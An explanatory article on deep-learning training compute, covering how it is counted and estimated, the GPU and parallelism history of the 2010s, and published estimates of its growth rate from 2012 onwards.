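# The growth of computing power in deep learning experiments since 2010 and its use in forecasting AI

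## What training compute is and how it is measured

In deep learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, programmers build a large adjustable formula called a neural network and let a computer tune it on examples until its output becomes useful, rather than writing out the rules themselves. Training compute, or just compute, is the amount of arithmetic this tuning takes, which is usually very large. In the largest deep learning experiments, it has grown several-fold each year since about 2010, while computers have gained speed much more slowly. Companies budget for compute, the European Union's AI Act uses it to set a legal threshold, and several well-known forecasts of advanced AI extrapolate its growth. Developers seldom publish the figure, so most of what is known about this growth comes from estimates.

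### From a network to a training run

A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and additions. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, passes them through a series of layers, and outputs an answer, such as a score for each kind of object the photograph might show. Each layer multiplies its incoming numbers by stored numbers, called parameters, and adds up the products. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. One trip through the layers from input to answer is called a forward pass, and using a finished model requires only forward passes.

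Training is the search for good parameters. They start as random values, so the model's first answers are useless. The computer runs a forward pass on a training example and measures the error, which is how far the model's answer is from the right one. It then runs a backward pass, working back through the layers to find whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would reduce the error. The computer adjusts all the parameters a little in the direction that helps and moves on to the next examples. A training run is the whole process, from random parameters to finished model.

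The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps the largest public database on the subject, explains why. For each layer, the backward pass calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs. The preceding layer's calculations use the second result. Each of the two calculations takes roughly as many operations as the layer's forward pass. Adjusting the parameters adds little, because developers usually do it once for a large batch of examples. Training on one example therefore takes about three times as much compute as using the model once.

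Training a network takes far more computation than using it once, mainly because training involves so many examples. AlexNet, the image-recognition network whose success in 2012 turned the field towards deep learning, went through 1.2 million images 90 times, which makes 108 million forward and backward passes. Each forward and backward pass together takes three times as much arithmetic as labelling one photograph, so training AlexNet took as much arithmetic as labelling 324 million photographs.

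### Amounts, speeds and doubling times

The unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with fractional parts. A machine's speed is the number of these operations it performs per second, which this field writes as FLOP/s. Many texts confuse the two, since "FLOPS" can stand for either. A speed of 10^15 FLOP/s is a petaflop/s, and 10^18 is an exaflop/s. An Nvidia H100, the chip used in many of the large training runs of 2024 and 2025, has a theoretical top speed of nearly one petaflop/s at the 16-bit precision common in AI work.

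Training runs are so large that people often measure them in a unit bigger than the FLOP. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), the analysis that made the growth of compute widely known, used petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the computation done by a machine performing 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 10^15 × 86,400 = 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, which OpenAI rounded to 10^20. Despite the word "day", the unit measures an amount of computation, just as a kilowatt-hour measures an amount of energy. Twenty-four such machines would do the same computation in an hour.

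Growth rates also come in two forms, doubling times and yearly factors. A quantity that doubles every T months grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) in a year, so the doubling time of 3.4 months that OpenAI reported for 2012 to 2018 means growth of about 11.5 times a year. Conversely, a quantity that grows by a factor of g in a year doubles every 12 × log 2 / log g months. Growth of 5 times a year, a figure that Epoch AI has used for the most compute-intensive models, is therefore a doubling every 5.2 months. Small differences in doubling time compound, so over five years the first rate gives growth of about 200,000 times and the second about 3,000 times.

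The older yardstick for such rates is Moore's law, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, under which the number of transistors that fit on a given area of chip doubles roughly every two years. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) notes that people often simplify this to a doubling of computing performance every two years. At that rate, performance multiplies by about 1.4 each year and by nearly 6 over five years. The comparison with training compute is slightly unfair because Moore's law describes what fits on one chip, whereas a training run can also grow by using more chips or running them for longer.

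### Why forecasters count operations

Progress in deep learning comes from better algorithms, from data and from compute. OpenAI chose to track compute because it is "unusually quantifiable", while the other two are hard to measure. There is no unit for the value of a new idea, and the number of words in a training set is a poor measure of the text's quality. Compute is counted in operations, a unit that means the same in 2026 as it did in 2012. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, also points out that developers can calculate a model's training compute before training begins, and that outsiders can in principle check the figure without access to trade secrets.

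OpenAI counted the compute used to train a single model, rather than the speed of a single chip or the capacity of the largest data centre, because it judged this number most likely to track how powerful the best models are. The distinction mattered a lot in 2018, because nobody knew how to spread one training run over all the chips that a large company owned.

That choice rests on a judgement, and it fits poorly with some important results that OpenAI listed in the same post, which had needed very little compute. *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used 0.089 petaflop/s-days. Neural Architecture Search, an automated search for better network designs from the same period, used 22 to 31. Ranking the two by compute would reverse their order of importance. Compute is an input, and a large amount of it can go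 into a method that produces nothing useful.

### Two ways to count

OpenAI estimated compute by two methods, and Epoch AI still uses both. The first works from the design of the network. Take the number of multiply-adds in one forward pass, where a multiply-add is one multiplication followed by one addition. Double it, since each is two operations. Multiply by three to cover the backward pass, then by the number of training examples, then by the number of times the training went through the whole set. For AlexNet OpenAI had:

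0.75 billion multiply-adds × 2 × 3 × 1.2 million images × 90 passes ≈ 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP ≈ 0.0054 petaflop/s-days

The second method ignores the network and looks at the hardware. Multiply the number of chips by the top speed of each, by the length of the run, and by the utilisation, which is the share of that top speed that the chips reached in practice. AlexNet's creators reported that training took between five and six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards. Each card had a top speed of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s, and OpenAI assumed that the program achieved a third of it:

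2 cards × 0.00158 petaflop/s × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 0.0058 petaflop/s-days

(The inputs as printed multiply to 0.0056 and 0.0057; the differences look like rounding.)

The two calculations share no inputs, so their agreement is evidence that neither is badly wrong. But agreement to within 7% is partly luck, because the 33% figure came from OpenAI's experience with graphics cards in general, and OpenAI warned that the second method "can easily be off by a factor of 2". The post also gives both results for four other systems.

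| System | Task | Counting operations (petaflop/s-days) | Hardware and time (petaflop/s-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Image recognition | 0.0054 | 0.0058 |
| Seq2Seq | Translation | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| VGG | Image recognition | 0.098 | 0.12 |
| Deep Speech 2 | Speech recognition | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Neural Architecture Search | Design of networks | 22 | 31 |

The widest gap here is a factor of 1.4. Later checks found similar gaps. Epoch AI found differences of at most a factor of 1.7 in a handful of models, and Erben and colleagues found an average difference of a factor of 1.4 across 23 models from Epoch AI's database.

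The preferred method depends on who is estimating the compute. Epoch AI favours counting operations, because outsiders who use the hardware method usually have to guess the utilisation. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method for regulators, since developers know their own utilisation and would rather disclose how many chips they ran and for how long than the size of their model and training set.

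### The rule for language models

For language models the first method shrinks to a formula that fits on one line. These models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. The forward pass takes 2, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes twice as many, which adds 4.

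Llama 3.1 405B is a good example because Meta published the details of its training. With 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens, the rule gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 440,000 petaflop/s-days. That is about 80 million times AlexNet's training compute. According to Erben and colleagues, a fuller calculation that includes the extra computation for long texts gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, so the rule's estimate is only about 6% too low. As a rough check, Meta trained the model on 16,384 H100 chips, which would have taken about 67 days at 40% of their top speed. That is within the two to four months that Erben and colleagues give as the usual length of a leading training run.

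The rule assumes that each parameter is used in one multiply-add per token, which isn't true of every network. AlexNet applies the same small filters at many positions across an image, so each filter parameter is used in many multiplications, and an estimate based on the number of parameters would be far too low. In a mixture-of-experts model, a type of language model that uses only some parts of the network for any given token, the estimate is too high unless it counts only the active parameters. The rule also gives too low an estimate for very long texts, because the part of a transformer that relates tokens to one another does more computation per token as the text grows.

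A simpler source of error is how multiply-adds are counted. Chips carry out a multiply-add as a single instruction, and some software for measuring programs counts it as one operation, but chip makers count it as two when they state top speeds. Mixing these conventions makes an estimate wrong by a factor of two.

### Where the estimates break

Numerical precision is one of those difficulties. A computer can store a number in 32 bits, or less precisely in 16 or 8, and each halving typically doubles the number of operations a chip can perform per second. OpenAI counted every addition or multiplication as one operation, regardless of format. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the manual for its database, does the same. An 8-bit operation therefore counts as much as a 32-bit one, though chips can perform it faster. Erben and colleagues see little harm in this, since at equal FLOP a model trained in 32-bit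 numbers performs only marginally better than one trained in 16-bit numbers. Precision causes trouble in the hardware method, because the estimator needs the chip's top speed for the format the developer used. MedBERT's developers reported training their medical language model for a week on one chip, but didn't report the format or whether they had used the chip's special circuits for matrix arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that these missing details could change the result by a factor of four.

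Estimators must also guess utilisation, the share of their top speed that chips achieve during training. Chips fall short of that speed because data arrives from memory too slowly, chips in a large cluster must exchange results, and some steps cannot start until others finish. Epoch AI now considers 30 to 50% typical for large runs. The values it collected up to the early 2020s ranged more widely, from 25% for OpenAI's GPT-3 to 56.5% for Google's LaMDA, both language models. An estimator who used OpenAI's standard figure of 33% would have overestimated GPT-3's training compute by about a third and underestimated LaMDA's by about 40%.

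Compute is harder to measure in reinforcement learning, because the usual idea of a training example doesn't fit. The model makes attempts and receives a score for each, and the computer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The attempts use compute too. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go in 2017, trained on games it played against itself. To choose each move, it searched through many possible continuations, which took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP. Adjusting the network on the resulting position took about 10^11 FLOP. By these figures from Erben and colleagues, counting only the adjustments would miss more than 99% of the compute.

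Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that, until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training, the long first stage on ordinary text, as for all later training. Applying the rule of 6 × parameters × tokens to the pre-training text therefore accounted for nearly all of a model's training compute. Around September 2024, developers began to use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning in the later stage, to produce models that work through a problem at length before they answer. To cover that stage, the rule also needs a count of its tokens, including those in attempts the developer discarded, and developers rarely publish this count.

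It is also unclear what counts as part of a training run. A developer may use a large model to write training data for a small one. Epoch AI asks whether the compute that trained the large model should count towards the small one, and leaves the question open. The European Commission (2025) had to settle it for legal purposes, because the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP may pose systemic risks. Under its guidelines, developers should count the compute used to generate any training data that is not publicly accessible, including data they discard. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer keeps the best 10, all 100 count. Developers do not have to count failed experiments, safety tests, or the earlier training of a "parent" model whose outputs the new model imitates. Erben and colleagues had proposed a narrower rule, which would also exclude the generation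 of synthetic data that could be used to train other models. The two rules could give quite different totals for a model trained largely on such data.

### Estimating what laboratories do not publish

Any estimate of training compute requires some information about the training run. In 2018, OpenAI could ask the researchers behind most of the systems it studied to confirm its numbers. Leading companies have since stopped disclosing the size of their models or how long they trained them. Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* asked researchers to report training compute routinely, but it has had little visible effect on frontier developers.

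Outsiders therefore work from indirect evidence. For GPT-4, released by OpenAI in 2023, Epoch AI estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP from second-hand reports of the chips used and the training time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released by Anthropic in early 2025, it had little more than the company's remarks that training cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". Converting that cost into chip time gave a roughly ninefold range, from 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. Price per token and response speed are weaker evidence. Larger models cost more to run and tend to respond more slowly, but profit margins also affect price, and new chips affect both price and speed.

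When even that information is missing, Epoch AI estimates compute from test results. For each standard test, it fits a curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute is known. For a model whose compute is unknown, it uses these curves to convert each test score into a compute estimate, then takes the median. Epoch AI tested the method on models with known compute, leaving their own data out of the fit. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model, was 4.6 times the true value.

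The method cannot distinguish a better algorithm from more training compute, because both can raise test scores. Epoch AI tried to limit this problem by comparing only models of similar efficiency. It did not apply the method to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because their scores also reflect the extra compute they use while answering. Its list of models above 10^25 FLOP, which runs to mid-2025, gives no figure for several of these models. Since most leading models now reason in this way, test scores have probably become much less useful for estimating training compute at the frontier.

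Partly for this reason, attention has moved from single models to whole companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of the total computing capacity of five leading developers and of how they divide it between research, training and serving customers. Chips are easier to trace than training runs, but a company's total does not show how much compute was used to train any one model.

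### How large the errors are

In 2018 OpenAI aimed to estimate training compute within a factor of 2 to 3 for systems since 2012. For the older systems it added in a later addendum, it aimed only for the right order of magnitude. Epoch AI now sorts its records into three grades, each with a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of 31. Estimates for the best-documented models are thus about as certain as they were in 2018, while those for closed models are much less certain. Epoch AI's manual gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative record. Developers can estimate their own models' compute far more accurately, and the European Commission expects them to be within 30% of the true value.

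These margins of error can be converted into time. If the compute used in the largest runs grows fivefold a year, an error of a factor of 3 shifts a model by about 8 months along the trend, a factor of 10 by 17 months, and a factor of 31 by a little over two years. Errors of that size have little effect on a trend that covers a decade and many models, but they are too large to tell from a few closed models whether growth slowed last year.

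## How deep learning experiments grew in the 2010s

Researchers in the 2010s usually published which chips they had used and for how long, so the large experiments of that decade are better documented than today's. A large experiment could use one graphics card for five days in 2010 and 800 of them for weeks by 2016. Faster chips and bigger budgets account for part of that growth. But for much of the decade, slow connections between machines and the training method itself kept researchers from using hundreds of chips effectively in a single experiment, however much money they had.

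### From processors to graphics cards

A graphics card, or GPU, contains hundreds of small processing cores that perform the same operation on different numbers at once. Manufacturers designed the cards to draw video games, but neural networks require similar calculations because each layer multiplies one large block of numbers by another. Ordinary processors (CPUs) have only a few cores, and by the late 2000s power limits had stopped their clock speeds from rising much further.

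In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) wanted to train networks with 100 million parameters, when the recent networks they listed had between 1.6 and 3.8 million. Training ran 12 to 72 times faster on an Nvidia GTX 280, a graphics card with 240 cores, than on a dual-core CPU, and the speedup was greatest for the largest networks. For a network with 45 million parameters, the card processed a million training examples in about 29 minutes, while the CPU needed more than a day.

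The main difficulty for Raina and colleagues was moving data. Multiplying two matrices of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers took about 20 milliseconds, but the arithmetic accounted for only 0.5% of that time. The rest was spent copying numbers between the computer's memory and the graphics card's. They therefore kept all the parameters on the card throughout training and sent the examples over in large chunks.

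The cards were also hard to program, because until 2007 programmers had to recast every problem as a set of graphical operations. That year Nvidia produced CUDA, a general-purpose programming language for its cards. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, used CUDA to train a plain network by the standard method on MNIST, a classic collection of handwritten digits. A single GTX 280 made the forward and backward passes 40 times faster. Their best network had 12 million parameters, trained for 114.5 hours and misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits. At a fortieth of the speed, the same run would have taken about six months.

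The best earlier method, which was more complicated, had misread 39 digits. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software". A difference of four digits on a nearly solved test was weak support for such a broad claim, though AlexNet soon provided better evidence.

The 2012 ImageNet contest asked programs to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) described the winning entry, AlexNet, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. It had 60 million parameters and used two graphics cards of a kind sold for home computers. The contest ranked entries by top-5 error, the share of photographs whose correct label is not among the program's five best guesses. AlexNet's top-5 error was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the next best entry, according to an online summary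 of the paper. Krizhevsky and colleagues also reported a top-5 error of 18.9% on the 2010 contest's test images, considerably better than earlier results.

### Sixteen thousand processor cores or twelve graphics cards

Google had meanwhile tried to train large networks without graphics cards. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a network with a billion parameters for three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores in total. Other large networks they knew of had around 10 million parameters. The training data were 10 million unlabelled still frames, each from a different YouTube video. The network had to compress each image and then reconstruct it, and the researchers wanted to know whether any part of it would learn to recognise objects without labels.

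One unit in the network distinguished faces from other images with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for answering "no face" every time. Other units responded to human bodies and to cats, and the experiment became famous for the cats. When the researchers retrained the network without the images in which a face detector had found a face, the best unit's accuracy fell to 72.5%, about the same as simple filters achieved, so the network had evidently learned to recognise faces from those in the videos.

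To use so many machines, Google split the work in two ways. It divided each copy of the network among 169 machines, each holding some of the parameters, which is called model parallelism. It also ran five copies, each on a fifth of the data. The copies sent their adjustments to central machines called parameter servers and got updated parameters back. No copy waited for the others, so one slow machine delayed only its own copy.

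Two years later a Stanford group that included Andrew Ng, a co-author of both the 2009 GPU paper and the Google paper, repeated part of the experiment at a small fraction of the cost. The Register (2013) put the cost of Google's equipment at around $1 million. The Stanford group trained a network of more than a billion parameters in a couple of days on three machines, each with four GTX 680 cards (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013, *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*). Their best face unit reached 88% on a comparable test. Coates and colleagues rated each card at about 10^12 operations per second, so the twelve cards could have performed at most about 0.024 petaflop/s-days in two days. That is only around four times AlexNet's training compute, far less than the figure of 16,000 cores suggests.

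The Stanford group's main contribution was a way to connect graphics cards in different machines. Cards inside one machine could exchange data quickly, but a machine could hold only four to eight before it ran short of power, cooling and processor time. The usual link between machines was Ethernet. If every card held a full copy of a network with 250 million parameters, or about 1 gigabyte, it could calculate the adjustments for one image in milliseconds but would need at least 8 seconds to send them to another machine over ordinary Ethernet. Coates and colleagues instead used InfiniBand, a supercomputing connection that carries up to 56 gigabits per second and could send the same gigabyte in about a seventh of a second. They also divided the network among the cards, as Google had done among its machines, to reduce the amount of data sent.

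Coates and colleagues could train a network of 11 billion parameters in about three days with 16 machines and 64 graphics cards. It did worse than their smaller network, with its best unit for faces scoring 86.5% compared with 88.2%, and its best unit for cats 69.4% compared with 73.0%. The design had hardly changed since Google's experiment, and they suspected that networks of this size would need new algorithms.

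### OpenAI's four periods

OpenAI divided the years up to 2017 into four periods according to the hardware behind the large results of the time.

| Period | Hardware | Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Limit on larger runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2012 | Seldom GPUs | No range given | GPUs not yet in common use |
| 2012–2014 | 1–8 GPUs, each of 1–2 × 10^12 FLOP/s | 0.001–0.1 | Few had the means to train on many GPUs |
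| 2014–2016 | 10–100 GPUs, each of 5–10 × 10^12 FLOP/s | 0.1–10 | Diminishing returns from data parallelism |
| 2016–2017 | Hundreds of GPUs, or specialised chips | No range given | Much higher, at least for some applications |

OpenAI's individual estimates mostly fit these ranges. In the second period, VGG, an image-recognition network, trained on four cards for 15 days. Xception, a later network for the same task, used 60 cards for 30 days, a total of 5 petaflop/s-days. The ranges describe only experiments that were large for their time. DQN, a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari video games, used 0.000027 petaflop/s-days, far below the lowest value in the table.

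In the last period, Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), chips designed for neural networks, became available, and connections between chips got faster. OpenAI gave equal weight to new ways of dividing the work among chips, such as very large batches, architecture search and expert iteration (the method behind AlphaGo Zero).

### Data parallelism and its limits

Data parallelism is the most common way to spread a training run over many chips. Every chip starts with an identical copy of the network. The computer divides each batch of training examples among the chips, so ten chips would get 100 images each from a batch of 1,000. Each chip runs forward and backward passes on its share to compute a gradient, a list of numbers showing how the error would change if each parameter rose slightly. The chips then exchange and average their gradients, and all make the same adjustment to their parameters,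 so the copies stay identical.

Fast connections speed up the exchange of gradients, but the adjustments must still happen one after another, because each depends on the parameters that the last one produced. This was one reason Raina and colleagues doubted that data parallelism would suit their algorithms at all. To keep more chips busy, a developer has to use larger batches, which saves time only if they improve each adjustment enough that training needs fewer of them.

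Larger batches improve training up to a point. The ideal gradient would be computed from all possible training examples, and a batch gives only an estimate of it, as a poll estimates a country's views. With ten examples, the estimate may be mostly noise, and using a hundred improves it a great deal. With a million examples, the estimate may already be almost exact, so adding another million doubles the computation but barely improves it.

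McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this into a formula:

progress per adjustment = greatest possible progress ÷ (1 + noise scale ÷ batch size)

The noise scale measures how much the gradient varies from one example to the next, relative to its average size. In its simplest form, it is the sum of the variances of the gradient's components divided by the square of the gradient's length. A batch one tenth of the noise scale achieves 9% of the greatest possible progress per adjustment, a batch equal to the noise scale achieves 50%, and a batch ten times the noise scale achieves 91%. The first tenfold increase in batch size therefore makes each adjustment 5.5 times as effective, and the second only 1.8 times.

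Over a whole training run the formula becomes a trade-off between time and computation:

(adjustments ÷ fewest possible − 1) × (examples ÷ fewest possible − 1) = 1

If a developer limits either the number of examples or the number of adjustments to 10% above its minimum, the other rises to 11 times its minimum. At the critical batch size, which lies between these two cases, training takes twice the minimum of both. According to the theory, this batch size roughly equals the noise scale, which is easy to measure during training, so a developer can estimate the useful number of chips without trying every batch size.

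The derivation rests on assumptions that the researchers themselves called unfounded, so the experiments are better evidence than the algebra. They trained networks on eight kinds of task at many batch sizes, and the noise scale generally predicted the critical batch size to within an order of magnitude. The values ranged from about 20, for a small network that compressed pictures of house numbers, to over 10 million, for a team of programs playing the video game Dota 2. The Dota figure is less certain because the researchers lacked the resources to test the full range of batch sizes on it. Harder tasks generally had higher noise scales, and the noise scale rose during training as the network improved, so large, difficult projects could use the most chips.

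McCandlish and colleagues found a critical batch size of about 15,000 for image recognition on ImageNet, and other groups had trained successfully on batches of up to 64,000. Yet for several years researchers had used much smaller batches on ImageNet and on Atari games. Large batches often fail without careful tuning, such as starting with small adjustments to the model and gradually increasing them, so researchers could easily miss that they could use more chips. The diminishing returns of 2014 to 2016 were therefore probably due partly to habit and technique and partly to a real limit.

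### Neural architecture search

Data parallelism spreads a single training run over many chips, but an experiment can also consist of thousands of separate runs. Zoph and Le (2016) used this approach at Google in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* to automate the design of neural networks, which had taken experts a lot of time.

A small network, the controller, generated a design one choice at a time. For each layer, it selected the height and width of the filters from a short list, then their number, and also which layers to connect. The computer built the network and trained it for 50 passes through 45,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten categories. It then measured the network's accuracy on 5,000 held-out photographs. Reinforcement learning used that accuracy as a reward, making the controller more likely to repeat choices that had led to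 accurate networks when it generated the next designs.

One hundred copies of the controller each trained eight networks at a time, using 800 GPUs in total. The search trained 12,800 networks and took 22 petaflop/s-days by OpenAI's operation count. That is an average of about 0.0017 petaflop/s-days per network, roughly a third of AlexNet's training compute. Because the networks trained separately and only their results had to reach the small controller, the search didn't need huge batches or a fast connection between the machines training different networks.

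Sources differ on how long the experiment took. *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), a survey, gives three to four weeks on the 800 GPUs, and OpenAI used 28 days in its second estimate, which came to 31 petaflop/s-days. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a later survey, gives two weeks, which would halve that estimate to about 16.

The search produced a network about as accurate as comparable human designs. Its best design misclassified 4.47% of the CIFAR-10 test images, and Zoph and Le reduced the error to 3.65% by adding 40 filters to each layer by hand. A similar human design had reached 3.74%, and another, which used a technique absent from the search, had reached 3.46%. The method did better on language. A second search designed a component for a network that predicts the next word in a text. That network scored 62.4 on the standard measure, where lower is better, compared with the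 previous best of 66.0.

Some of this success came from the number of trials. In a follow-up, *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), Google researchers compared the controller with random choice of designs, giving each the same compute. The controller's best network was more accurate by just over 1% on CIFAR-10, but random choice also found workable designs. Researchers soon greatly reduced the compute such searches needed, in part through weight sharing, which lets candidate networks reuse one another's parameters instead of training each from scratch.

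OpenAI counted the whole search as the training of one system. If it had counted only the training that the winning design received during the search, the experiment would rank below AlexNet in computing power. Counting the whole search is defensible because the controller learned from all 12,800 networks, but it means the trend includes a very large set of trials alongside single long runs.

### AlphaGo Zero

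AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, used about 1,860 petaflop/s-days, at least 60 times as much as neural architecture search. That fits OpenAI's statement that compute grew more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. The program trained by expert iteration, in which a network learns from its own play. On each turn, the network proposes promising moves and estimates who is winning. A search program uses this output to explore many continuations and usually finds a better move than the network would alone. After the game, training adjusts the network to predict the search's moves and the game's result. The improved network then makes the search stronger in later games.

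This method suits large numbers of chips because the games do not depend on one another. A developer can run thousands at once on separate chips and collect the positions afterwards. Choosing a move took hundreds of times as much computation as adjusting the network on the resulting position (see the previous section), so developers could run nearly all the work in parallel without enlarging the batch. At about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move, 1,860 petaflop/s-days would be enough for about three billion moves.

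Go is unusually well suited to such an experiment. A computer can apply the rules exactly and tell who has won, so it can produce as much training data as the developer is willing to pay for. Few practical tasks offered anything similar in 2017, which may be why OpenAI said that the limits on parallelism had risen "at least for some applications". OpenAI's largest worked example outside games was Google's neural machine translation system, at 79 petaflop/s-days, and that number was partly a guess. OpenAI's estimate started from 96 GPUs running for nine days, which comes to only about 2.5 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI then multiplied this by roughly 32 because Google had trained the version it put into service on far more text.

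### Important results that needed little compute

OpenAI published a separate list of influential work from the same years that used very little compute. Besides the transformer, mentioned in the previous section, the list includes the following:

| Result | Date | Compute (petaflop/s-days) |
|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec, which represents words as lists of numbers | October 2013 | Less than 0.00045 |
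| Variational autoencoders, which learn to generate new data | December 2013 | Less than 0.0000055 |
| Generative adversarial networks, pairs of networks that learn to make realistic images by competing | June 2014 | Less than 0.006 |
| *Learning to Align and Translate*, which introduced the attention mechanism that transformers rely on | September 2014 | 0.018 |
| Adam, a rule for deciding how far to adjust each parameter | December 2014 | Less than 0.0007 |

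OpenAI considered these numbers less certain than its main estimates, and most are upper limits. The trend follows only the experiments that used a lot of compute for their time, so these numbers do not contradict it. Many of the large experiments depended on the small ones. Zoph and Le, for example, trained their controller with Adam in a search that used at least 30,000 times as much compute as OpenAI's upper limit for Adam itself.

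## The growth rate from the perceptron to 2026

Estimates of how fast training compute has grown since 2010 range from doubling every 3.4 months to doubling every 10 months, with even slower growth for a few years around 2020. The estimates all use much the same method. Researchers choose a set of AI systems, estimate the compute used to train each one, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of compute against date. The slope of the line gives the doubling time. The results differ because researchers chose different systems and years, and because two Go programs from 2017 used far more compute than other systems of their time.

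### From the perceptron to AlphaGo Zero

OpenAI fitted its 2018 trend to 15 systems. Each had to be fairly well known, to have used a lot of compute for its time, and to come with enough published detail for an estimate. On the fitted trend, compute doubled every 3.4 months, a figure OpenAI's post originally gave as 3.5. Compute grew more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet in September 2012 and AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, whereas doubling every two years would have increased it only about 7-fold. The first and last systems alone give nearly the same rate as the full fit, since 300,000-fold growth is about 18 doublings in 61 months, or one every 3.3 months.

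In 2019 OpenAI extended the series back to 1959 with ten older papers. The earliest described the perceptron, a very simple neural network that learned to sort patterns. Later ones described networks such as NETtalk, which learned to pronounce English text, and ALVINN, which learned to steer a vehicle. Where it could, OpenAI rebuilt the old models in code and counted their operations. From 1959 to 2012 compute doubled about every two years, close to Moore's law. At that pace the 18 doublings between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero would have taken about 36 years.

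OpenAI suggested that the earlier growth rate reflected both the limits of the available computers and how much researchers were willing to spend. It also noted that the "AI winters", periods when funding and interest collapsed, had little visible effect on the trend. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the data cover only systems that learn, while much of the investment in those decades went into expert systems, which follow rules written by people and need no training.

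### A sample of 123 systems

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 systems published between 1952 and 2022. Each system had to learn from data, report experiments and advance the state of the art. It also had to meet at least one test of importance, such as more than 1,000 citations or use in a notable setting. Papers from 2020 onwards had not had much time to gather citations, so the researchers used their judgement to choose among those. OpenAI's trend describes the systems that used the most compute. Sevilla and colleagues did not require a system to have used a lot of compute, so their main trend describes important systems in general.

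To measure the uncertainty, Sevilla and colleagues refitted each line 1,000 times on random resamples of the data. Each time, they also multiplied every compute estimate by a random number between a half and two to allow for errors in the estimates. Before 2010, compute doubled every 21 months (95% range: 17 to 29). From 2010, it doubled every 5.7 months (range: 4 to 9). Starting the second period in 2012 instead barely changed the result. They preferred 2010 because several groups were already training large networks on graphics cards by then.

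Sevilla and colleagues also identified a separate group of very large systems, beginning with the first version of AlphaGo in late 2015. These systems used 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as expected from the main trend, and their compute doubled more slowly, about every 10 months. The researchers attributed the jump to the budgets of large companies. They first picked the group by eye and then found a statistical cut-off that reproduced their choice. Lower cut-offs enlarged the group from 20 systems to 32 but lengthened the doubling time only from 10.3 to 11.6 months. The growth rate is therefore fairly insensitive to which systems are included, but this does not show that the group is distinct, and the researchers said they were not confident that it was.

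### Why 3.4 months became about six

The difference is due more to the period covered than to the number of systems. When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their data to OpenAI's period, they had 31 systems, twice as many as OpenAI, and found a doubling time of 3.7 months. Adding the following four years changed the estimate much more. The table shows their doubling times in months, with 95% ranges in brackets.

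| Period | All systems | Without the very large systems | Very large systems only |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 3.7 (2.8–6.2) | 4.5 (3.2–7.8) | 3.0 (2.1–3.5), from September 2015 |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 4.5 (3.3–7.1) | 4.2 (3.1–6.0) | 8.7 (5.4–14.6) |
| September 2012 to February 2022 | 5.7 (4.9–6.8) | 5.7 (5.0–6.8) | 10.7 (7.8–27.2), from September 2015 |

In the first column, growth over the whole period is slower than growth in either half because the line drops in the middle. The line for the first half ends at about 10^21 FLOP, and the line for the second half starts at about 5 × 10^19, twenty times lower. OpenAI's series ended just after the AlphaGo programs had raised the line far above what most researchers were using. Leaving out the very large systems reduces the drop to a factor of about five.

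Sevilla and colleagues considered two explanations for this. Either there was one trend, which slowed after 2017, or OpenAI had combined two trends, one for ordinary systems and one for very large ones. They favoured the second, partly because ordinary systems grew at about the same rate before and after 2017. But the doubling time for very large systems rose from 3.0 months to 8.7, so the second explanation also includes a slowdown. The 3.0-month figure is based on only seven systems. Under either explanation, a doubling time of 3.4 months described growth fairly well up to 2017 but poorly after that.

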